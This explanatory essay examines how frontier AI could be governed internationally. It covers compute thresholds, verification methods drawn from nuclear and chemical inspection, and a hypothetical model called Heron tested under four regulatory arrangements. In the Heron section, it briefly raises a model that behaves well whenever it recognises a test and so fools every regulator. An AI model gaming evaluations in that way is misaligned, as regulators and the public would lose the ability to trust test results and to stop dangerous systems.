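Unlike a board such as Carney's, an agency with a central mandate would make decisions that bind even governments that disagree with them. No such agency exists for AI. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that could lead to one. The signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

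### What the September call leaves open

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is about a page long in full, also asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

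None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on the list. Their absence matters because Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and the IAEA depends on the Security Council for its most serious penalties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported.

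The text of the call does not say that the institution's standards would be binding, but some coverage made it sound stronger. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* says the leaders urged "binding safety measures", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that would set binding standards.

The word "convene" leaves most of the difficult questions open. Suppose the institution learns that a model in California can break into hardened networks without human help, and it calls a meeting for the following week. Calling the meeting does not settle who tests the model, who decides whether it has crossed the threshold, or whether the developer must stop using it before then. The governments at the meeting might have the power to order a shutdown, or only to issue a statement. If they needed a consensus,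 the developer's home country could block any decision.

Hindustan Times notes that governments would have to negotiate these details. The vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, because leaders could sign without accepting a limit on any particular company.

### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

A much more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. MIRI's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superhuman AI.

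| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
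| Research that would advance superhuman AI or make the agreement harder to verify | Restricted |

The chip rule makes the training limits easier to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds). Reaching it much sooner would require a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide.

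MIRI's proposed limits are far stricter than any existing threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk at ten times the computation that MIRI would ban, and then requires safety work rather than a halt. DeepSeek's V3, trained with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train under MIRI's limits. A ban would also do far more harm when applied to a harmless model than rules that mostly require paperwork.

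Inspectors would monitor chip factories and data centres, and could use intelligence from members to visit suspected undeclared sites. The draft allows "protective actions" as severe as cyberattacks and military strikes on the hardware of any country that tries to build superhuman AI, even one that never joined.

These penalties are meant to deter, and the threat might be believable to a small country. It is much less believable to the United States or China, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI itself accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

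### How nuclear inspectors use a threshold

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. Its inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

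A country can lawfully own far more than one significant quantity of nuclear material under inspection. The significant quantity is the smallest loss that inspectors must be able to detect. They aim to detect it within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing.

The system works in stages:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities.
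2. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. If the country has accepted a further agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice.
4. If something does not add up, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the country to the Security Council.

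The IAEA can withdraw its technical help or suspend a country's membership, but it cannot impose sanctions. Only the Security Council can make sanctions binding on every UN member.

Once an agency sets a threshold, it also faces pressure not to change it. In the 1990s the nuclear experts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the IAEA's significant quantities should be about one-eighth as large, because a skilled designer needs much less material to build a weapon, but the IAEA has kept its figures. An AI threshold could go out of date within a year or two, whereas nuclear physics stays the same.

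North Korea's case shows what can happen after an agency detects a violation. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images suggested that it had hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council.

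The inspectors found the discrepancy in less than a year. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the main reactor for eight years, and then North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the nuclear treaty. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later, more than 13 years after the inspectors found the discrepancy.

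### Tonnage limits and challenge inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a harder task in one respect, because many of the chemicals it monitors have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, groups them by danger and sets different quantity thresholds for each group.

| Group | Example | Amount that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, with few peaceful uses | Sarin | A country may hold at most 1 tonne, for purposes such as medicine and protection |
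| Schedule 2, with some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | A plant must declare more than 1 tonne a year and can face routine inspection above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, with large industrial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | A plant must declare more than 30 tonnes a year and can face routine inspection above 200 tonnes |

(Three especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits.) This two-step design would suit AI quite well. The agency could require developers to declare a model at one level and admit inspectors at a higher one, so that its few experts would not spend their time on ordinary models.

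Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can block an abusive request within 12 hours if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so. Otherwise, the accused country must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it can cover up equipment or papers unrelated to the accusation.

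No country had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2025. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. If members of an AI agency could request such inspections, they might be just as reluctant to do so.

The OPCW's great success was with weapons that countries declared. When the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, the organisation had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes declared by its members. The United States and Russia, which held most of the weapons, had both let foreign inspectors work inside their destruction plants for years. This success is little evidence of how well the OPCW can deal with undeclared weapons, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was close to the most they could do without the Security Council.

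The 108-hour limit would also be too long for some AI inspections, because a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy the 700 gigabytes of DeepSeek's R1 to another site in under ten minutes. An AI agency would do better to look for things that are hard to move, such as thousands of chips and their power supply.

### What an AI agency could check

An AI agency could copy the IAEA's declarations and visits immediately. It has no equivalent of weighing plutonium, though some methods are already usable.

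| Subject | Methods that work now | Methods still only proposed or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Company records, cloud bills, whistleblowers, satellite pictures of large data centres | Secure logs inside chips, with inspectors re-running parts of the training |
| Chip locations | Sales records, visits, counting, optional location software | Compulsory location checks that a hostile government could not defeat |
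| Evaluation results | Repeating a test with the developer's help | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, without giving inspectors its weights |
| Inference | Customer checks and usage logs at commercial providers | Checks that would work against a capable state |

Training computation is easiest to verify at the largest scale. At 40% efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days and draw roughly 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show a building of that size and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

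A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 1,000 of the same chips for 29 days. They would draw 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. The lower limit in MIRI's draft therefore offers more protection but is much harder to check. As algorithms improved, the agency would have to lower the limit further.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what a data center's chips are training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was holding. The developer would keep a full record of its training, and inspectors would compare fingerprints from a sample of chips with that record. They would also re-run short parts of the training to confirm that the recorded data and code produced the next set of weights. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the record would suggest a secret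 training run. Chips would need tamper-resistant logging, and the agency would have to account for chips sold without it.

An agency can estimate a **chip's location** by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer that sent the signal. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another machine. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers can choose to install.

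**Evaluation results** are less like a quantity of uranium than either of these. Inspectors could repeat a cyber test, but they would face the same problems with harnesses and test awareness that testing institutes face today. An agency could confirm that a developer reported its result honestly and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

Controls on inference, the running of a finished model, can draw on the most commercial technology. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The ratings cover only whether the technology is in production, so a top-rated method may still lack the assurance a regulator would need. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Someone who modifies an open model can also remove its built-in restrictions, though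 controls on its hosting platform may remain in place.

These ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater who checked seven of the 20 agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Many people would reasonably oppose an agency that read their conversations with chatbots.

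Existing methods could therefore support an agreement among countries that mostly intend to comply, and could probably also detect a very large secret data centre. They would be less likely to detect a smaller project hidden by a determined government. The main evidence in that case would come from spies and whistleblowers, as it often does with nuclear weapons.

### Arguments over a central authority

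Supporters of global rules point out that one careless developer can harm people everywhere. Guterres argues that national measures are not enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

Suppose ten countries each have one frontier developer, and each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The total yearly risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. If nine countries made their developers perfectly safe, the risk to people in all ten would fall to 1%, unless the dangerous work moved to the tenth country. This is a strong argument for including the countries that host frontier developers, but a weaker one for waiting until every country has joined.

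The American objection is about who should have the authority. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and a related dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

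This objection seems overstated when applied to the panel, whose job is to summarise research. It is stronger against an agency that could stop an American company's product. A voter in Ohio can help remove a president who regulates AI badly but has no comparable way to remove an international inspector. On the other hand, a model that can help make a biological weapon or attack power stations is surely a matter of peace and security.

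The United States also accepted limits on its sovereignty when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. A similar clause might persuade the United States to join an AI treaty. However, it would also let the country refuse the most important inspections, and other countries would demand the same right.

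Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a serious danger here because so many qualified experts have worked for developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the UN in September to ask for oversight, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. They may believe their own warnings, but large companies can also afford compliance costs that would put a new rival out of business, and a ban on large training runs would leave their existing models in use while stopping anyone else from training equally capable ones.

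Recruiting inspectors from universities and security agencies would help, as would banning them from joining a developer soon after leaving the agency. The agency could also publish its methods and let outside researchers challenge its decisions. These measures would not remove the problem, because the agency would still need developers' help to understand their newest models.

Others fear that the agency itself would have too much power. It might reverse some of what Guterres criticized in September as an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals, but it would know where the world's chips were and could decide who may build the most capable systems. If one government came to control the agency, it could hold back its rivals and exempt its own projects. Companies or countries that the agency treated unfairly might have no other authority to turn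 to.

The division of labour between the IAEA and the Security Council gives some protection against this, because inspectors can only report violations and cannot punish anyone on their own. The same arrangement left North Korea unpunished for 13 years. One compromise would be to let an AI agency order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require governments to approve anything longer. The agency could then act quickly, and a bad decision would expire unless governments extended it.

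Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the project is a distraction. In his view, governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and those companies would carry on during the years it took to negotiate a treaty. He told cash.ch that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

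An international agency would take years to set up. Even the IAEA, which governments created unusually quickly, opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took over four years to go from signature to entry into force. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, but those laws have gaps. For example, it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal tests. Enforcement also depends on governments that can compel the developers to comply, and the American government does not want foreign regulators punishing its companies.

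### The American, Chinese and European positions

In May 2024, the United States joined 26 other countries and the EU in signing a statement in Seoul. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the British announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statement did not create an authority to act on those risks.

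President Trump has since taken a much harder line. The day after the Finnish and Norwegian call, he told the UN that he would not "stifle growth" and that the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and presented AI as a race with China that America must win. On this view, a treaty would mainly slow down the country in the lead.

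China has been more supportive of international governance in its public statements. President Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI and called for cooperation. In the February debate, the representative of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for comprehensive frameworks that include them fairly, and China's own representative wanted the UN panel to concentrate on helping countries build expertise. None of these statements commits China to opening a data centre to foreign inspectors, which is much harder than calling for cooperation. China also did not sign the September call.

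The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. Guterres had urged a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Days later, after Trump met Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

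An incident channel would help if agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because officials could quickly establish that the attack was not deliberate. It would not set a threshold or allow an inspection, but larger agreements have started this way. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in August 1967, and countries began signing it less than a year later.

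European governments are pursuing a broader agreement. The Paris declaration of 9 November is more detailed than the September call but leaves authority with national governments. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they will also study a specific mechanism for international cooperation, and developers agreed to build ways to interrupt their models.

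The French copy of the declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas where participants agree on the need for urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not. The difference may be only an editing mistake, but verification is the part that would need intrusive powers.

The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the Paris meeting, but none of their countries was among the first signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. CeSIA has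 also asked the EU to support Carney's technology stability board.

European officials saw an opportunity when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

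The new Congress could pass American rules that match European ones if Trump signed them or two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and 67 of the 100 senators must then approve it. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

Each of the EU's three routes has a different weakness. The G7 could move fastest because it is small, but China is not a member. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block an agreement. At the UN, the General Assembly could set up a body without American support, as it did with the scientific panel, but its resolutions generally cannot compel countries to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but either country can veto them.

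## One model under four enforcement arrangements

Long before frontier AI, people argued over whether one authority or several should deal with a danger that crosses borders. Most of the evidence comes from fishing, trade and climate change.

### One authority or many

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, is the best-known defender of overlapping (polycentric) authorities. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that countries should not wait for a global solution to greenhouse gas emissions. The usual theory predicts that nobody will cut emissions unless an outside authority forces them to, because everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they contribute. She and two colleagues reviewed case studies and experiments and found many free riders, but also a surprising number of people who cooperated. Cooperation depended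 heavily on people trusting others to cooperate too.

She also pointed out that large authorities make large mistakes. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that cod stocks were close to collapse, but the Canadian government trusted its own model until the stocks collapsed in 1992. Under an international scheme that paid for emission cuts, companies earned so much for destroying the gas HFC-23 that they began making it just to destroy it. Buyers paid over €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

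Ostrom was candid about what goes wrong with many small schemes, and each problem has a counterpart in AI:

| Problem in climate policy | Counterpart for a capability threshold |
|---|---|
| Leakage: a factory moves to a country with looser rules | A developer trains or tests its model where no threshold applies |
| Inconsistent policies: a new technology sells only where it fits the rules | A developer has to prepare one model for several different tests |
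| Free riding: a country benefits from others' cuts and makes none | A country lets its own developer sell while others pay for caution |
| Inadequate certification: unqualified consultants approve projects | Inexperienced evaluators declare a model safe |

Partial efforts help more in climate policy than in enforcing a capability threshold. If Denmark emits a tonne less, that helps a little whatever Texas does, as long as the emissions don't move elsewhere. But if three markets block a dangerous model and a fourth sells it, an attacker can still get it from the fourth. Ostrom also relied on trial and error to learn which policies work, but that is a poor way to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

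*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared the two approaches using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. A central body has more influence over governments and costs less to take part in, which matters to a poor country that cannot send experts to ten meetings. But it is slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit better, later proposals.

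It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules discourage countries from joining. "Forum shopping", in which a government or company picks the body that suits it best, can weaken rules, but it can also get around a deadlock, as it did when campaigners moved the effort to ban landmines to a new treaty.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than structure, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. By that standard, coordination was poor in 2026. Government testers agreed on some methods, but the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers, and nobody had clear power to stop a dangerous internal test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats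 the choice between centralised and fragmented governance as open. It weighs the difficulty countries face in handling cross-border harm alone against the drawbacks of coordination, such as lost sovereignty, fewer experiments and long negotiations.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers uniform global enforcement unrealistic while governments distrust one another, hold different information and have different priorities. Mengesha prefers compatible procedures that countries can connect later, and proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies state in advance what they would do if a particular danger appeared. European officials could then see whether their American counterparts planned to pause a model that had failed a European test.

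Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players who were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate. This is particularly worrying for capability thresholds because AI regulators face similar uncertainty. Where a model falls relative to a threshold can depend on the test.

Mengesha accepts that a registry cannot guarantee compliance, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later. This argument is persuasive for sharing warnings, which takes little effort, but less so for deciding whether a model may go on sale, because one government that ignores its own plan can put everyone at risk.

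Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that debates about structure neglect power. His essay reviews a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and objects to its frequent claims about what "we" should do. Governments control markets and chips, while companies decide what to build and when to release it, and neither group may want to use its power for a common purpose. Enforcement can depend as much on a government's willingness to act as on its legal authority. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce them.

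Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a study of more than a hundred AI governance institutions that found no hierarchy among them. In their own comparison of 15 institutions and agreements, those that admitted members based on shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety, while those open to every country tended to put more emphasis on development and sovereignty. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, would be open to every country, but it scored only one out of five for working structures such as a secretariat, a budget and voting rules. The paper is a draft based largely on founding documents, so it is better evidence of what these bodies intend than of what they do.

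### An invented model called Heron

Suppose an American developer has built a model called Heron, which can break into well-defended networks without human help. The developer plans to sell it in the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan. All four have written the same cyber threshold into law, and each has a regulator that can test a model and block its sale.

The developer gives the regulators access to the model on day 0 and plans to launch it on day 30. A test takes 20 days and a national decision takes five more. The timings are illustrative.

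| | Overlapping regulators | Coordination body | Mutual recognition | Central mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | All four, with their own methods | All four, with an agreed method | One lead regulator | The central agency |
| Who decides | Each regulator for its own market | Each regulator, after a joint recommendation | Each regulator, normally following the lead | The agency's council |
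| When a ban could start | Day 25 | Day 28, after a three-day meeting | Day 25 in the lead's market, day 30 elsewhere | Day 30, after a ten-day vote |
| Where a ban applies | Markets whose regulator finds the danger | Markets whose regulator accepts the recommendation | Normally all four | All four |
| Who hears an appeal | Courts in each market | Courts in each market | The lead's courts on the test, and each market's courts on its ban | One tribunal |

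Suppose regulators overlap, and the American test misses the danger but the other three find it. Heron is then banned in Europe, Britain and Japan but goes on sale in the United States on day 30. The developer can challenge the bans in three legal systems, and if it wins in Tokyo, it can sell in Japan while the other bans stand. A hospital in Lyon probably has no way to challenge the American decision to allow Heron, even if an attacker uses the model against the hospital.

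A coordination body would let the American regulator see the other three results on day 20. The regulator could then repeat the tests that had exposed the danger and change its mind before the launch. But if it still disagreed, or if its government wanted to protect the developer, the body could only recommend a ban. The body might criticise the United States in a peer review a year later. The developer would have nothing to appeal at the international level.

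Under mutual recognition, Heron would normally go on sale in all four markets if the American regulator led, but it would go on sale in none if any of the others led. A safeguard clause, like the one in the transatlantic agreement on medicines, would let a regulator reject the lead regulator's result. The agreement would also have to specify whether the other three bans ended if a British court threw out the British test result on appeal.

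No country can build a system of shared certification alone, as Ansari notes, but some countries would gain more from it than others. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes aligning regulations as a possible form of soft power, through which countries good at mutual recognition could gain disproportionate influence. A government might therefore compete to become the lead tester partly for influence rather than safety.

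Under a central mandate, Heron goes on sale everywhere or nowhere. A mistaken ban would close every market to the developer, though one successful appeal would reopen them all. The mandate could give the agency authority over Heron's use inside the company, which an ordinary sales ban would not affect. But American officials or courts would still have to enforce the agency's orders in California.

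Access to chips could give governments a reason to obey. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules and reward countries for taking part by giving them access to advanced chips. The agency would supervise national systems, so it would not have a full central mandate over individual models. Like limits on chip exports, the reward would do little to sway the United States.

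All four arrangements assume that somebody can stop Heron. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the abilities to build, check and stop an AI system currently belong to different people, with no structure connecting them. It calls a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Regulators could hold a drill, preferably before an emergency, in which they order the developer to shut down a harmless model. This would show whether the right people can be reached and whether the shutdown works.

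### How many dangerous models the regulators would catch

Suppose each of the four regulators has an 80% chance of detecting that a model like Heron has crossed the threshold, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model. These are illustrative probabilities, not measurements of real tests. If the regulators' errors are independent, meaning that one regulator's mistake does not make another's more likely, then:

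- the chance that at least one detects a dangerous model is 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998;
- the chance that all four detect it is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41;
- the chance that at least one wrongly flags a safe model is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

A single recognised or central test detects the dangerous model with probability 0.8 and flags the safe one with probability 0.05.

If each regulator acts only on its own result, four separate tests block the dangerous model in an average of 3.2 of the four markets, the same as one shared test. The two arrangements may therefore protect about equally well against a danger that stays inside one country. But if anyone who can buy Heron can attack people anywhere, the public is protected only when all four markets block it. Four regulators that don't share their findings all block it 41% of the time, about half as often as with one shared test. If all four act on any one regulator's alert,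 they block it everywhere 99.8% of the time.

Sharing alerts is therefore most valuable when harm crosses borders, though acting on every alert would also block many safe models. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring two alerts:

| Rule for blocking a model everywhere | Chance of blocking a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One recognised or central test finds danger | 80% | 5% |
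| At least one of four tests finds danger | 99.8% | 19% |
| At least two of four tests find danger | 97% | 1.4% |
| All four tests find danger | 41% | Less than 0.001% |

If one in ten models really crossed the threshold, about 63% of bans under the one-alert rule would hit safe models, compared with about 11% under the two-alert rule. The two-alert rule also does better than the single test on both counts. A sensible procedure might be to pause a launch for a week after one alert, while the other regulators re-examine the model, and to ban the model after a second alert.

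A central agency could get the same advantage by commissioning tests from four independent teams. But separate governments may be more likely to keep their tests independent, since a central agency would be tempted to save money by using one team.

Mutual recognition would work badly if a developer could apply to one regulator after another and use the first clearance in every market. Heron would then have a 59% chance of going on sale, because it would be blocked only if it failed all four tests. To prevent this, members would need to allow only one application per model and tell one another about every failure.

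The calculations flatter the four regulators because real tests are unlikely to be independent. Regulators may use the same software, questions or automated graders, and they all get the model from the same developer. Suppose that half the time a shared method makes all four get the same result, and the other half their errors are independent. The chance that at least one detects Heron is then:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.998 ≈ 0.90

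The chance that all four testers miss it rises from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 10. If all four always got the same result, three of the tests would be a waste of money. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could also fool all four, even if each had written its own questions.

Shared methods do raise the chance that all four regulators detect Heron, from 41% to about 60%, which helps if they don't share alerts. Regulators that do share alerts would be better off agreeing on a common way to report results while writing their own questions and choosing their own tools. Mengesha similarly prefers compatible procedures to uniform ones.

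### What it would take to deter the developer

The developer might also be tempted to launch Heron before the tests finish. Suppose it has a yearly turnover of €50 billion and expects €20 billion of that to come from Heron. A fine of 3% of turnover, the maximum for most large developers under the EU's AI Act, would be €1.5 billion. A 30-day delay would cost about €1.6 billion in sales (€20 billion × 30 ÷ 365).

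On these illustrative figures, a developer would do slightly better by launching early even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine. A delay of more than about 27 days would cost it more in lost sales than the fine would. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than half an hour of Heron's sales.

Losing a market is far more expensive:

| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh €1.6 billion in sales |
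|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine of 3% | €1.5 billion, once | Even certainty is not enough |
| Heron banned in a market that provides a quarter of its sales | €5 billion a year | About 33% |
| Developer excluded from a market worth a quarter of its turnover | €12.5 billion a year | About 13% |

The AI Act's restrictions apply to models, so the middle row is closer to what the Commission could order. A ban is also a less certain threat than a fine of the same size, because a government may lift the ban once local customers complain.

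The sales figure probably overstates the cost of waiting, because many customers would buy Heron a month later. If the developer recovered half the delayed sales, the wait would cost about €0.8 billion, and a 55% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter the developer. But a delay could cost much more if a rival launched first and kept the customers.

Faster testing would also reduce the temptation. Each day of delay costs the developer about €55 million in sales, so cutting the wait from 30 days to 10 would save it about €1.1 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If checking took longer than building, regulators would know that they needed more testers or that developers needed to slow down, and could act before the next launch.

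### How the real cases compare

Few real authorities have had all the powers of Heron's regulators, and their procedures have varied much more.

| Case | Speed | Reach | Evidence required | Appeal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The European Union's rules for the most capable models | Four months from first questions to a possible formal case | The EU market | An evaluation that raises serious concern, for mitigation measures | The EU's Court of Justice | Providers supply most of the evidence about themselves |
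| American state laws | Incident reports due in 72 hours or 15 days; no power to suspend a model | Developers and models with a link to the state | A breach of the act or of the developer's own framework | State courts | Developers set their own thresholds |
| The American order that stopped Claude Fable 5 worldwide | Under seven hours | Worldwide, through the developer's servers | No published standard | To an official who works for the one who signed the order | No stated threshold |
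| The 2026 agent incidents | 83 days before OpenAI emailed Australia | Mostly each authority's own territory | Mostly the developers' own records | No public order to appeal | No clear power to stop an internal test |
| DeepSeek and models whose weights are public | Two days in Italy; no block in Berlin after almost eight months | Apps and official use, but not private copies | A privacy breach or security concern | Courts, for binding orders | Copies of the weights remain available |
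| Government testing institutes | No binding deadline | Models that developers agree to share | Test results, which vary with the method | No binding decision to appeal | No power to demand or block a model |
| Mutual recognition in aviation and medicines (the 737 MAX) | Groundings began the day after the second crash | Each authority's own territory | Enough doubt about safety to stop flights | Each authority's own legal process | European officials relied on an incomplete description |
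| The Financial Stability Board and related bodies | Years; some members had not adopted the 2017 bank rules by the end of 2025 | Countries that put the standards into law | Peer review, mainly of written rules | No binding decision to appeal | Countries can delay without penalty |
| An international agency with binding powers (nuclear inspections) | Over 13 years from finding North Korea's discrepancy to the first sanctions | Countries that accept inspections; Security Council sanctions bind all UN members | Measurements that contradict a country's declaration | No ordinary appeal, but five countries can veto sanctions | Governments may not act on what inspectors find |
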